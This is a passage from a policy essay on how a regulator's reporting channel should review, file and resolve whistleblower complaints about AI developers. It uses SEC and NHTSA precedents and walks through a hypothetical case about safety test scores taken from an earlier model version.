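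In the first ten months of the prosecutors' scheme, up to March 2014, prosecutors reviewed nearly 1,200 decisions and overturned about one in seven. That is a substantial error rate among challenged decisions, but victims challenged only around 1% of those that qualified.

At that rate, reporters would request a review of about nine of the 925 dismissals in the earlier thousand-report example. If those nine were no better than average, the second reviewer would probably find at most one of the 70 true reports. People who ask for a review may well have better cases than those who don't, but a channel would still miss most of its mistakes unless it also rechecked some dismissals at random.

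Who reviews a case can affect the outcome. In the mid-2010s, the police watchdog for England and Wales upheld about twice the share of appeals against local police investigations that police forces upheld when they heard such appeals themselves. The watchdog received the more serious cases, so the gap overstates the reviewer's effect, but it is still a reason not to let the team that closed a report decide the appeal.

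For years, SEC policy required staff to dispose of documents from preliminary inquiries that never became formal investigations. Staff destroyed thousands of files, reportedly including some on Madoff, so an investigator who received a new complaint could not read earlier ones. The SEC adopted its current practice on files after these problems.

Keeping a file is of little use if nobody rereads it. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in some General Motors cars. The agency decided against it then and again in 2010. GM recalled the cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could cut power to the airbags, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM had held the engineering records, including those for a redesigned switch that it had given the old part number. But NHTSA had a copy of a Wisconsin state trooper's 2007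 report on an October 2006 crash, which connected the switch to the airbags.

A channel should therefore search its closed files whenever a new report arrives about the same developer, team or safeguard. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would have come up at least twice in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, the founder of the Midas Project and a lawyer at another advocacy group said the models involved appeared to have reached the framework's highest cyber level. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI how it had classified those models, when, and who had decided, and later wrote that he had received no answer. The attack involved different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it does make OpenAI's safeguards for internal use a more urgent subject than they seemed then.

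The Midas Project made another complaint in September. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that OpenAI had adopted a new governance framework in May, in which it promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disputes the group's interpretation and says it complies with the law. Anyone can check whether the levels are in the published documents, but only OpenAI knows whether it assigned them privately. If the state had closed the February complaint as a one-off misunderstanding, this second dispute over the company's promises would be a good reason to review that complaint again.

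### What the accused developer is owed

A developer that faces a finding needs to know what it is accused of and on what evidence. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. Hearing the developer also helps the channel avoid errors, since the developer may know of a second test run that nobody else has mentioned.

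The channel can wait to notify the company until it has secured the records. If a detail essential to the case would identify the reporter and she won't let the channel disclose it, the channel shouldn't rely on it against the company, because the company had no chance to answer it. Some true allegations will remain unresolved as a result.

Individual engineers deserve the same chance to respond as the company. The company might be content to blame a junior employee, so the channel should hear from that employee separately.

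Regulators tend to neglect clearing companies of wrongdoing. When the SEC's staff close an investigation without recommending action, they may send the company a letter, but the SEC warns against reading it as an exoneration. That warning is reasonable if the staff merely found too little evidence, but unfair if they found proof of innocence. The California Attorney General's silence about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint similarly disadvantages OpenAI, which can say it is confident it complied but cannot point to anyone who has agreed.

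When a channel finds that a public accusation is false, it should publish that finding as prominently as the accusation was made and explain how it reached it. If the accusation was never public, the developer may prefer a private letter, since a public announcement would reveal that someone had complained.

### The evaluator's report from intake to closure

Suppose the evaluator takes her report to a regulator that has investigative powers and access to a technical panel. Neither of California's offices has both in full. She alleges that the published scores came from an earlier version, and that her manager told her at her desk that the old scores were good enough.

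1. On the first day, an intake officer writes down what she saw and what she heard, and asks what would prove her wrong. She says a later run on the released model would. The regulator orders the company to preserve its test records for every model released that quarter.
2. Screening takes a week. She can name the table and the dashboard, so the regulator opens an inquiry and asks the company for the date and model identifier of each run behind the scores.
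3. The register shows that all the runs used the earlier version. The company says that the two versions are practically the same.
4. The panel repeats the tests. The earlier version completes 12% of the dangerous tasks, as published, and the released one completes 19%. The panel concludes that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.
5. The company's framework promises to test "each model we release". The company argues that this covers a family of closely related versions. The regulator disagrees, and sends it provisional findings with two weeks to reply.
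6. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at 30%. The regulator sees no reason to set a stricter limit for this model, so it leaves it on the market.
7. The regulator questions the manager, who denies the remark. Nobody else heard it, and no message mentions it.
8. The evaluator reads the draft decision and points out that the manager also approved the table for the previous model. The regulator checks that table too, and finds it accurate.

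A member of staff who did not work on the case then reviews the decision before it goes out.

| Question | Who settled it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scores come from an earlier version? | Regulator, from the register | Substantiated |
| Did the difference matter? | Technical panel | Substantiated |
| Did the company break its promise? | Regulator; the company may go to court | Substantiated |
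| Was the released model unacceptably dangerous? | Regulator, using the panel's results | Refuted, at the limit the framework sets |
| Did the manager dismiss her concern? | Regulator | Unresolved for lack of evidence |

The company must publish a corrected table and test the final version next time. The decision makes no finding against the manager and says the lack of a record neither supports nor contradicts the evaluator's account.

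The regulator keeps the file. If an evaluator on another team later reports that the same manager told her that old scores were good enough, the regulator can reopen the question and interview all three.
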